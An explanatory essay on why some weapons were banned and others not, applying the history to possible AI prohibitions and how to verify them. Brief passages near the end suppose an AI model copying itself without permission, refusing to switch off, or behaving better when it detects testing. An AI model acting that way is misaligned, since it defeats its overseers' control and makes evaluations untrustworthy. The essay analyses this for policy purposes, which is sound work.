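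Governments also discussed both in the same negotiations. In 1978 they began negotiating what became the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. They started with seven types of weapon, but the convention adopted in October 1980 covered only three. It banned weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect, and it restricted mines and incendiary weapons such as napalm. Armies may not use incendiaries against civilians, or against military targets in places where civilians are concentrated, but may still use them on soldiers elsewhere. The convention set no specific rules for cluster munitions.

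Rosert's explanation is salience. To measure it, she collected every article in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* that mentioned either weapon between January 1945 and October 1980, along with the records of the relevant international meetings. She then coded the passages for what they described and how they described it. These are her ratios of napalm to cluster munitions:

| What she counted | Napalm for every 1 on cluster munitions |
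|---|---|
| Attention in the two newspapers | 7.3 |
| Protests and other mobilising events | 14 |
| Statements shaming users or makers | 8 |
| Attention in the UN General Assembly | 20.6 |

Napalm first became well known during the Korean War, when the UN's daily communiqués listed it among the weapons in use. Readers showed little reaction for almost two years, until *The Guardian* printed a detailed description of a person burned by napalm in March 1952. Letters, church statements and resolutions followed within weeks. Attention faded when the war ended, but the word was familiar by the time American troops entered Vietnam in large numbers in 1965. Protesters picketed Dow Chemical, which made napalm, and used napalm to burn draft files. Between 1967 and 1970, newspapers published more about these protests than about napalm's use in combat.

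Cluster munitions never had a comparable period. Neither newspaper mentioned them in its reports on anti-war demonstrations, though there were a few mentions of protests against Honeywell, a manufacturer. An American pilot whom Rosert quotes explained the difference: "People have this thing about being burned to death." Everyone knew that napalm burned people, and most people have been burned at least slightly, so they could imagine it. Newspapers described cluster munitions more vaguely and rarely reported what the bombs did to a body.

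Diplomats who discussed cluster munitions condemned them almost as readily as napalm, but few raised the subject. In the meeting records, 80% of the relevant statements about napalm were stigmatising, compared with 71% for cluster munitions. Seven countries led by Sweden had proposed banning both weapons in the 1970s, but the proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, and the group dropped it to pursue subjects on which agreement looked more likely. By the preparatory conference for the 1980 treaty, only Mexico was still pressing for a ban on cluster munitions.

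Napalm, by contrast, had an advantage at the end because delegates felt they couldn't go home without a rule on it, even though the protests were long over and the press hardly covered the talks. One participant compared a treaty that left it out to a fire brigade that had forgotten its hose. The United States held out until the last days, then gave way, and the Soviet Union followed.

### Did attention cause the campaign, or the campaign attention?

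Campaigners try to attract attention, so a weapon with a big campaign will get more coverage. Rosert therefore looks at which came first, and finds that coverage preceded the campaign for both napalm and cluster munitions. During the Korean War, napalm got a fairly high level of coverage for 12 months before anyone in the two papers shamed its users, and for nearly two years before any protest. Cluster munitions got a low level of coverage for about two years before anyone mobilised against them.

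That's good evidence about how the process started, but weaker evidence about the whole period, because much of napalm's coverage in the late 1960s was about the protests, and the ratio of 7.3 includes that coverage. Rosert accepts that attention and protest influence each other. She also counted protests from the same two newspapers in which she measured attention. If editors found napalm more interesting, they would have printed more about protests against it, and both counts would have risen.

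Her figures also suggest that attention alone wasn't enough. For the same amount of coverage, napalm had about twice as many reported protests and similar events as cluster munitions (14 divided by 7.3). Rosert attributes this partly to the fear of fire. In the events of 1952, too, a long run of neutral reports had little effect until one article described what napalm did to a person. Readers of that article reacted to something close to obvious unacceptability.

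Timing mattered too. In 1978, the year the negotiations began, cluster munitions got more coverage than napalm because of a scandal over Israel's use of American ones against civilian targets in Lebanon. But the scandal was a single event with little follow-up, and diplomats had already spent years discussing other proposals. A shocking incident may therefore do little for a ban without earlier work toward one.

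### Who decides which weapons get a campaign?

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the American political scientist Charli Carpenter (2011) argues that which weapons become international causes depends largely on a few highly connected organisations, and less on newspapers. Smaller groups may worry about a weapon for years, but little happens until one of the central organisations takes up the issue. In arms control, these are mainly the ICRC and the campaign group Human Rights Watch. In a blog post on the article, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, Carpenter (2011) adds that the agenda depends as much on relations among advocacy groups as on their relations with states.

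She compared land mines and blinding lasers, which had become subject to bans, with depleted uranium (a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells) and autonomous weapons, neither of which central organisations were seriously considering.

The napalm case is a problem for her account if gatekeepers are supposed to decide the final outcome. The ICRC put both napalm and cluster munitions on its agenda, yet only napalm got a rule. UN secretaries-general took up napalm and neglected cluster munitions because they saw it as their job to reflect public feeling. Even the ICRC waited to take up cluster munitions until they had received some attention in Vietnam. The two accounts are compatible if news coverage influences what gatekeepers notice and gatekeepers then decide which weapons get a professional campaign.

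Autonomous weapons were soon a test of Carpenter's theory. Academics had been warning about them since the mid-2000s and founded their own committee in 2009, with little political effect. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in 2013, and governments began discussing the weapons at the UN that year. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. The ICRC has since set out critical elements for a legally binding treaty in a working paper (ICRC, 2026). Carpenter therefore seems to have been right about what it takes to get a weapon onto the agenda. But there is still no treaty, which suggests that even the most influential organisations can't secure a ban on their own.

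### Do states give up only weapons they don't need?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and national interest, think that states agree to ban a weapon when it is obsolete or nearly useless, and that the moral language comes afterwards.

Rosert has two pieces of evidence against this. The United States had just used enormous quantities of napalm in Vietnam, which it is unlikely to have done if napalm didn't work. Opponents of a ban also brought studies to the negotiations showing that incendiaries were effective and in some ways better than the alternatives, but they still lost. Mines are another counterexample, at least initially, because armies called them indispensable until campaigners commissioned research that contradicted them.

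Napalm was useful and was still restricted, so states don't restrict only useless weapons. But they may be more willing to restrict weapons their militaries value less. Rosert shows that napalm and cluster munitions were both useful but doesn't show that they were equally useful, and has no measure of how hard each country's military fought to keep each weapon. If generals cared more about cluster munitions, that could explain both the resistance to the proposal and the like-minded countries' decision to drop it. Armies also gave up less than the word "ban" implies, because the restriction on napalm still let them use it on enemy troops in open country.

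Military value seems to affect how strict a rule is and which countries accept it. Several of the largest military powers avoided the mine treaty or tried to weaken it. Rifles and artillery, which no army can do without, have never come close to a ban, although campaigners could easily find victims and photographs. Revulsion and attention probably matter most for weapons that armies would like to keep but could manage without.

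Armies went on using cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Kosovo and Iraq, among other places, before a treaty banned them in 2008. Restricting them in 1980, along with napalm, might have prevented some of that use and the deaths it caused. However, the main users included the United States and the Soviet Union, and either might have refused to sign a convention that restricted them. The case is strong evidence that similar hazards can be treated very differently, but weaker evidence that countries could have agreed on a better list of weapons to restrict.

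### Why killer robots are not land mines

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without human intervention. The campaign against such weapons has borrowed much from the campaign against landmines, including the demand for a ban and the argument that the weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers. Like the campaigners, Rosert and Sauer want binding rules, but they think the borrowed strategy is a poor fit for autonomous weapons.

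Rosert and Sauer's main objection to comparing autonomous weapons with land mines is that a land mine is a kind of object, while autonomy is a function that almost any weapon could soon have. A crew might switch it on for one task and off for the next, and a drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one flown by a pilot on the ground. Some air-defence systems have attacked targets automatically for decades, and Rosert and Sauer count the Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds something to hit, as already fully autonomous. Because it is unclear which weapons belong to the category, it is hard to turn people against it.

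Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Mines take off limbs and blinding lasers destroy eyes, but an autonomous drone inflicts the same wounds as any other drone. In 2020 there were no casualty counts or photographs of victims. The phrase "killer robots" gets attention but makes the danger sound like science fiction, and governments that oppose a treaty can say it is too early to discuss one.

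The claim about civilians has a different weakness, because better software could make it false. Rosert and Sauer prefer the argument from human dignity, which doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy. They also recommend replacing the demand for a ban with a positive duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, which would remove the need to define the category.

Such a duty looks like good advice for AI systems generally, since many of the feared behaviours also depend on how people set up and supervise a system. The advice on dignity is more doubtful. Rosert and Sauer expect ordinary people to react viscerally to appeals to dignity, and polls for the campaign have found majorities against autonomous weapons in many countries, mainly on moral grounds. But an objection to machines that kill should not depend heavily on whose soldiers they protect, and Americans in the 2015 experiment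 were much readier to support weapons that were effective and protected US soldiers.

### Geneva, November 2026

The campaign's best chance so far came at a CCW review conference in the third week of November 2026. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting the negotiations.

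*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his view of who is to blame is partisan, but his account of the changing text is unusually detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the key words were in square brackets, which mark disagreement in a diplomatic draft, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight, it became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.

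At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a call for states to negotiate and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3.30, the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) described Russia and some other countries as stalling while negotiators considered a non-binding deal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty.

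Lack of attention can't be the main reason autonomous weapons haven't been banned. They have had a memorable nickname, a global campaign against them, and opposition from Guterres and Pope Leo XIV. Rosert never argued that salience was sufficient, and this case shows that it isn't. The outcome in 1980 also depended on the same two powers, which gave way partly because years of protest had embarrassed the United States over napalm. In 2026 neither country had a comparable reason to be embarrassed. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts, but no victim is as widely known as the children in the 1972 photograph of a napalm attack at Trang Bang. Both countries also want to remain free to develop the weapons, as the realists would expect.

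Supporters could now leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as the mine campaigners did. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against this because only 30 countries backed a ban and none of the usual leaders, such as Norway or Canada, had taken the lead. They cite research suggesting that a new international rule spreads by itself once about a third of all states (about 64 of the UN's 193 members) support it, including some influential ones. If Løvold's "clear majority" means more than half of the CCW's 128 parties, support for negotiations has reached that number. But the influential countries are still missing, and a country that supports negotiations may not support a ban.

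Rosert and Sauer's other suggestion was to stay in the CCW and change its procedure, since consensus is a tradition there and not strictly required by the treaty. In November, a majority vote would have produced a mandate to negotiate, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to join any resulting agreement.

### Which AI hazards resemble napalm?

Three features favoured a ban on napalm more than one on cluster munitions, and an AI hazard might share them: people could picture the injury, the harm was clearly linked to whoever caused it, and the weapon had a name that set it apart from ordinary bombs. The ratings below are judgements based on the record so far.

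| AI hazard | Victim people can picture | Short causal chain | Easy to tell from permitted uses | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Napalm |
| Help with biological weapons | Not yet | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Loss of control | Not yet | Disputed | Partly | Mixed |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Cluster munitions |
| Power centralization | No | No | No | Cluster munitions |

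AI systems for making sexual images are the easiest to ban, because the victim is identifiable and the offender directly caused the harm. The EU banned them less than a year after the Grok scandal.

AI-enabled cyberattacks resemble cluster munitions because AI doesn't make the harm they cause distinctive. Rosert writes that after years of city bombing, cluster munitions didn't stand out as a particular kind of bomb. Similarly, a hospital that loses its records may never learn whether a person or a model found the flaw, and the public has been reading about hacked companies for decades. People already fear such attacks, but no equivalent of the 1952 article has described a particular person whom an AI-enabled attack plainly hurt. That could change quickly if an attack caused a death in an intensive care unit.

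Biological weapons are a mixed case. People are already horrified by them, which would make campaigning much easier. A treaty has banned the weapons since the 1970s, so a rule against AI help could be linked to it, just as campaigners linked mines to weapons of mass destruction. But a model that helps a terrorist may look the same from the outside as one that helps a vaccine researcher, which is the problem Rosert and Sauer found with drones.

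Loss of control has a similar advantage, because people can easily imagine an AI that won't switch off, and the fear that mines escape the control of the people who lay them was part of the case for banning them. The cause of any harm is easier to dispute, though, since a company can say that the system did something nobody asked for. Unauthorised copying is easier to define but has no immediate victim.

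Power centralization seems harder to ban than cluster munitions were, because cluster munitions killed people directly. The harm from concentrated power results from many separate decisions, like the hunger that activists blamed on the International Monetary Fund.

Rosert suggests that her findings apply to rules that begin with outside campaigners, meet resistance from governments and raise mainly ethical questions. Capability thresholds are technical, so a lack of public attention may hurt them less. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 after the ICRC had spent years persuading officials at expert meetings, with much less public campaigning than there was against mines. But an expert who wants a limit on a model's hacking ability has far more to explain than the ICRC did, because people already understand what blindness is.

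## Do bans that rest on public revulsion work and last?

A ban that people understand at once should be easier to enforce. This is the best argument for putting the obvious cases on a list of AI prohibitions. It owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how enemies who barely communicate manage to limit a war.

### Some gas and no gas

The main European powers never used gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, considers other limits they might have settled on, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind. "No gas" was so simple that nobody had to guess. Schelling's general point is that parties who can't fully communicate tend to converge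 on a focal point, a solution that stands out from the alternatives, and that differences of degree seldom stand out.

Schelling thought focal points also matter when people can talk. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can hold firm there, but if he drops to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. In the Korean War, the distinction between atomic weapons and all others worked as a limit. Schelling thought a limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to keep.

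A conspicuous line helps because each party knows where it is, even if they have never discussed it, so everyone can recognise a breach. A single gas shell breaks a rule of "no gas", but under a rule of "some gas" the two sides could dispute whether that shell was allowed. Governments that want to punish the offender have less to explain and can expect more support. Both sides also have a reason to hold back when provoked, since they may not find another limit in time if this one fails.

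Some simple arithmetic shows how detection and punishment combine. Breaking a ban pays if

*G* > *d* × *s* × *L*

where *G* is what the offender gains, *d* is the chance that others detect the breach, *s* is the chance that they then punish it, and *L* is what the punishment costs the offender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 10 and the punishment costs 100. If the public is so revolted that punishment is 90% likely, but the chance of detection is only 5%, the expected cost is 4.5 and cheating pays. If the public cares less, so that punishment is 40% likely, but the chance of detection is 50%, the expected cost is 20 and cheating doesn't pay.

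Revulsion can also prevent breaches that nobody would detect, because some officials won't do something that disgusts them. But anger in other countries won't deter a government without such scruples if it expects nobody to notice the breach.

People need only a clear line to know what is banned and to recognise a breach. Schelling found that rivers and lines of latitude have served as limits in war, though few people feel disgust when an army crosses one. Revulsion matters more for punishing a breach, because leaders need public support for sanctions or military action. Even so, Schelling suspected that we overrate the pressure of public opinion, and that it works partly by helping both sides settle on the same answer.

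An act can also be repellent without being clear, as help with biological weapons is.

A round number can make a threshold stand out a little. Schelling noticed that governments sharing the cost of a relief agency in the 1940s settled on 1% of national product. The figure of 10²⁵ computing operations, which appears in both the EU's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill, may stand out for the same reason. It's still a weaker focal point than zero, since a developer who needs slightly more can fairly say that nothing special happens at 10²⁵. A line that stands out also isn't necessarily a good one. Schelling warned that the only solution two parties can converge on may be unfair to one of them or a nuisance to both.

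### Seventy-two thousand tonnes

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but let governments possess it. Schelling didn't think the protocol explained why the European powers refrained from using it. He describes their restraint as voluntary and reciprocal in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. Each side could answer gas with gas, and the protocol only gave them an agreement they could choose to keep.

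Italy attacked Ethiopia with gas in the 1930s and Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and neither victim could retaliate. Both attacks were plain and shocking breaches of the Geneva Protocol, but other governments did little to punish either. Meanwhile, several countries built up huge stocks of chemical weapons, which the protocol allowed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well as use. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons. Eight countries had declared weapons, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at a plant in Kentucky in July 2023. A member may also demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory,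 though no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

Inspectors can verify the destruction only of weapons they know about. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government in response. The government delayed repeatedly, but 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left the country, and NDTV reported that an American company destroyed the last of the declared stockpile in Texas in early 2015. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, which must have hidden some sarin or made more.

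Syrian forces also dropped chlorine on towns. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but inspectors could not eliminate the world's supply, because water treatment plants need it.

Revulsion did lead to some punishment. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 and struck again in 2018, with Britain and France. But Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council, and President Assad, who was fighting to stay in power, seems to have decided that using gas was worth the consequences. He ruled until December 2024. The rule was clear and investigators detected the violations, but punishment failed to stop them.

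### Mines after the treaty

The treaty against anti-personnel mines relies on governments to report on themselves. It has no inspectorate, but the campaigners who pushed for the ban check the reports in an annual survey. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes this monitoring as an attempt to hold governments to account, not a "formal inspection regime". Even so, 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Only Greece and Ukraine are in breach of their deadlines for destroying stockpiles, which passed in 2008 and 2010.

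The campaign has also counted the people killed or injured each year:

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,807 |
| 2006 | 6,232 |
| 2013 | 3,308 |
| 2020 | 7,093 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

The first two figures are from Article 36's *Fifteen years after the landmine ban the number of new casualties halves* (2012). The third is from Landmine Monitor (2014), which adds that casualty recording had improved, so the true fall was probably larger. The last is from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

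Recorded casualties fell by 62% between 1999 and 2013. The treaty deserves some credit, since it requires members to clear their minefields, but several wars also ended in those years. Casualties later rose, but that doesn't show that the treaty failed. Just over half the casualties in 2025 occurred in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined. The totals also include people hurt by unexploded shells and home-made mines. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines, the weapon diplomats mainly had in mind in 1997, accounted for a quarter of the total. But the number of casualties from these mines had risen to 1,540, from 439 in 2020.

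When the 2025 survey came out, 31 countries had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. Yet Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that for more than two decades the United States made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for clearance. No treaty obliged it to do any of this, so its restraint is some of the best evidence that stigma can influence a country that refuses to sign.

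That restraint has since weakened. In late 2024 President Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographical limits on American use of them.

### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five are on or near Russia's border. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said the military threat had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Russia, which is not bound by the treaty, has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Lebanon joined as the five were leaving, and the treaty now binds 162 countries.

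The armies had been unenthusiastic about mines, although realists would expect countries to leave a ban when the weapon becomes useful again. Landmine Monitor quotes the commander of Estonia's forces telling parliament in December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, that "there is currently no need for us to withdraw". Latvia's commander had said in January 2024 that his country had more efficient weapons than mines. In 2022 Finland's armed forces didn't regard mines as a critical capability.

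Ministers may have learned something that the generals hadn't said in public, or they may have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they were serious about defence. Either way, disgust at mines was too weak to keep the five countries in the treaty, even though they had regularly condemned Russia's mines and voted for the UN's annual resolution supporting the ban. A petition against the withdrawals gathered at least 80,000 signatures across Europe, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025).

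The treaty doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied at their December meeting that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". But they had no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and few governments wanted to punish a country that Russia had invaded.

A ban on mines is as clear as a ban on gas, but the five countries faced an enemy that had not accepted the ban. In the Second World War, each side had a reason to keep its gas in storage because the other was doing the same. When Finland gave up mines, Russia did not restrain itself in return. An AI ban that binds only some competitors would likewise restrict its members without restraining the others.

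### Inspectors or disgust?

People hated poison gas from the First World War onwards, but governments kept stockpiling it for decades and destroyed their stocks only under a treaty that banned possession and required inspections. This suggests that revulsion, helped by fear of retaliation, did more to limit use, while the treaty and its inspections did more to eliminate the weapons. The comparison is rough because the Cold War had also ended by the time governments destroyed their stocks, and the two largest owners, Russia and the United States, had less use for them.

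Disgust without inspection wasn't enough to make the ban on biological weapons work. People find deliberate plague at least as horrifying as gas, but the 1972 treaty has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret programme for almost twenty years.

Inspection matters most for bans that a government could break without leaving victims or debris. Most members of the mine ban destroyed their stocks without any inspectors. Once an army lays mines, they injure people, who go to hospital, and they stay in the ground for deminers to find, so campaigners with modest budgets can notice most large breaches. A germ laboratory, by contrast, can look like a vaccine plant for decades.

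### Would Americans approve of a nuclear strike?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many scholars attribute this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a feeling that using such weapons is unthinkable. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether ordinary Americans have that feeling.

Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both options had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of participants preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to about 39% when the conventional missiles had a 70% chance, and to just over half when they had a 45% chance. People who objected to the nuclear strike mostly worried about setting a precedent that other countries might follow,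 which is closer to Schelling's reasoning than to a taboo.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave participants a harsher choice, modelled on the one President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, the United States is at war with Iran, and continuing the invasion would probably kill another 20,000 American soldiers. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city might end the war instead. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill two million. About 60% of the first group and 59% of the second would have approved of the strike, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

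Participants who approved of the strike wouldn't all have chosen it themselves, since some people will back almost any decision a president makes in wartime. The choices on offer also mattered. War on the Rocks reports that in another version, 41.1% of participants were willing to accept a deal that let Iran's supreme leader keep his religious role but not his political power. A real president would usually have such options, and would also hear from generals and allies. Washington Monthly points out that the experiment's fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion.

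*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on later online experiments, begun in 2019, that all use versions of the Iran story. Answers depended heavily on the context and on the person, including their politics and how punitive they were, and the researchers conclude that there is no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war. These results make 60% a poor forecast for any particular crisis, but they are hardly evidence of a firm taboo.

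A ban also needs outsiders who will condemn a breach. Schwartz (2024) quotes a 1950 American policy paper, which predicted that the public at home would probably rally behind a nuclear war but many more people abroad would doubt it was just. In experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz varied which country used the weapon. According to an article in Lawfare, people supported a strike by an ally or partner as readily as one by their own government. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so participants didn't have to consider retaliation.

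All of these surveys asked about hypothetical scenarios, and most people have never had to think hard about destroying a city. The answers still fit the results of the 2015 experiment on autonomous weapons. If public aversion to nuclear weapons is this conditional, it can't be the main reason that nobody has used one for 81 years. Fear of retaliation, fear of losing a very clear line, and the scruples of the few people who make the decision are better explanations. These surveys didn't sample those few people. So a line may last without deep public revulsion. Campaigners who rely on revulsion alone should expect it to weaken when a government says that the banned thing would save its own people.

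### What could an AI inspector see?

Poison gas and landmines kill people visibly, but many of the AI behaviours that worry experts produce no evidence an outsider would notice. The entries below are judgements.

| AI prohibition | Who would notice a breach? | What would an inspector need? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | The person shown, if the image circulates | The image and the app that made it |
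| Social scoring | People refused a service, if they learn why | The scoring system's records |
| Posing as a human | Often nobody at the time | Records of conversations |
| Copying itself without permission | The developer, if it is watching | Logs from the developer's computers |
| Help with biological weapons | Perhaps nobody before an attack | Expert tests and records of use |
| Hacking ability above a set level | Whoever tests the model | The model itself, and enough time |

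Public anger at a practice does not make violations of a ban easier to detect. Most people would support a rule against AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and what counts as a breach is fairly clear, but a breach might consist of a few files moving between two computers in the same building.

Testing a model before release would help, though rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model makes an unauthorised copy of itself in one of every 10,000 tasks. An inspector who watches *n* tasks has a chance of seeing no breach equal to

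(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

After watching 10,000 tasks, the inspector would still have about a 37% chance of having seen no unauthorised copies, and would have to watch about 30,000 to bring that chance down to 5%. A company that gave the model a million tasks a day would get about 100 unauthorised copies a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in actual use. Inspecting sarin does not change it, but some AI models can often tell that they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

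Hardware is the nearest equivalent to a chemical stockpile. Training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so inspectors could find the buildings and count the chips. This would make a limit on computing power easier to verify than a limit on hacking ability. Such a limit would have the clarity that Schelling wanted, but breaking it would disgust almost no one. It would also need regular revision, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

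Inspecting hardware would do little to control models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it, and anyone who has the files can copy them. The OPCW could confirm that a rocket was destroyed by watching it go into a furnace, but nobody can be sure that every copy of a model has been deleted. General-purpose models also pose the same problem as chlorine did in Syria, because both have millions of legitimate users.

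Chemical inspectors have a treaty right to enter a declared plant, whereas outside testers of AI models have mostly needed the developer's permission. Where a ban specifies no way to detect a breach, volunteers could sometimes check compliance themselves, as the mine campaigners do, for example by downloading a nudifier app to see whether it works. But if a model copied itself inside a company's data centre, outsiders would probably first learn of it from an employee, so legal protection for employees who report breaches might help the ban more than even a large increase in public support.

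## Does an easy ban help or hinder a harder one?

The EU now bans nudifier apps but not AI models that help people make biological weapons. Someone campaigning for a ban on those models might regret the nudifier ban. Parliaments have limited time and voters have limited attention, so one visible success could persuade both that AI has been dealt with. Researchers use the term "crowding out" when action on one problem reduces support or attention for action on another.

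The first ban could also help a campaign for a harder one, because it leaves behind wording that drafters can copy, officials who know how to enforce it and activists who have worked together. Both effects could occur at once. Crowding out would work mainly through voters and ministers, while the help would come mainly through lawyers, diplomats and campaigners.

### Is there a limit to worry?

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment falls when another worry grows. Her work and that of the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh suggested that the 2008 recession had displaced some concern about climate change.

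The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world and 33% chose COVID-19. But people discussed climate change much less on Twitter, where the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

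*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it any less. The researchers, who included Weber, concluded that attention may be finite but found little evidence that worry is.

Political scientists at Stony Brook University disagreed. They found that tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 deaths rose, and concluded that this supported Weber's original idea, according to an abstract quoted in the blog post *The finite pool of worry* (2022). The emotion in tweets is weaker evidence about worry than surveys that asked people directly.

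A government can't pass ten major laws at once, even if survey respondents call ten problems very serious. *What has happened and what has not happened* (Knill and Steinebach, 2022) examined the policy agenda in Germany and found that the economy gained attention during the pandemic while immigration and climate lost it. It also found that subjects that lost attention in four earlier economic crises rarely regained it afterwards, unless their advocates linked them to a later crisis.

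This is the most worrying evidence for anyone who plans to start with an easy ban and return to the hard one later. But a pandemic takes far more of a government's time than a ban on one kind of app, and EU legislators added that ban to a package they were already negotiating.

### A painless policy and a painful one

In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether offering one policy reduces support for another. They asked Americans to imagine being policymakers and consider a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a "nudge", a mild measure that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In other versions, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied. The table gives the share who supported the tax.

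| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Nudge also on offer, or first |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 2, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 3A | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the harder measure was lower in all seven comparisons, by about 14 points on average, although three of the differences could be due to chance. The effect appeared even among the policy graduates, about half of whom had worked on public policy. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge, which was roughly 86% in experiment 3A in either order. On this evidence, a campaigner can ask for the hard measure first without losing support for the easy one.

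The researchers also tried a nudge about retirement savings, and support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax, and many thought it would work about as well. When the researchers explained that the green nudge would cut emissions only slightly, support for the tax recovered to 72%, and support for the nudge hardly changed.

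*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews this and similar research and finds that crowding out is often small. It recommends telling people how little a small step achieves and presenting it as part of a larger goal. An AI campaign could easily follow that advice, for example by stating in its press release for a nudifier ban that the law does nothing about cyberattacks.

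A carbon tax also costs voters money, while a limit on AI models' hacking skills mostly costs AI companies. Voters would therefore have less reason to favor a painless alternative. Ministers who want to avoid a fight with the industry would have more reason to favor one, but nobody has run this experiment on ministers.

Evidence from an actual policy is more encouraging. In October 2015 England began charging shoppers five pence for a plastic bag. Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues (2019), in *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior*, surveyed people before and after. On a five-point scale, each extra point of support for the bag charge went with about 0.2 points more support for similar charges on plastic bottles and excess packaging. For a higher fuel tax the figure was 0.01, practically zero. If people had become keener on the environment in general, their support for the fuel tax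 should have risen too. Support for the bag charge seems to have carried over only to similar policies, but there was no sign that it reduced support for other policies.

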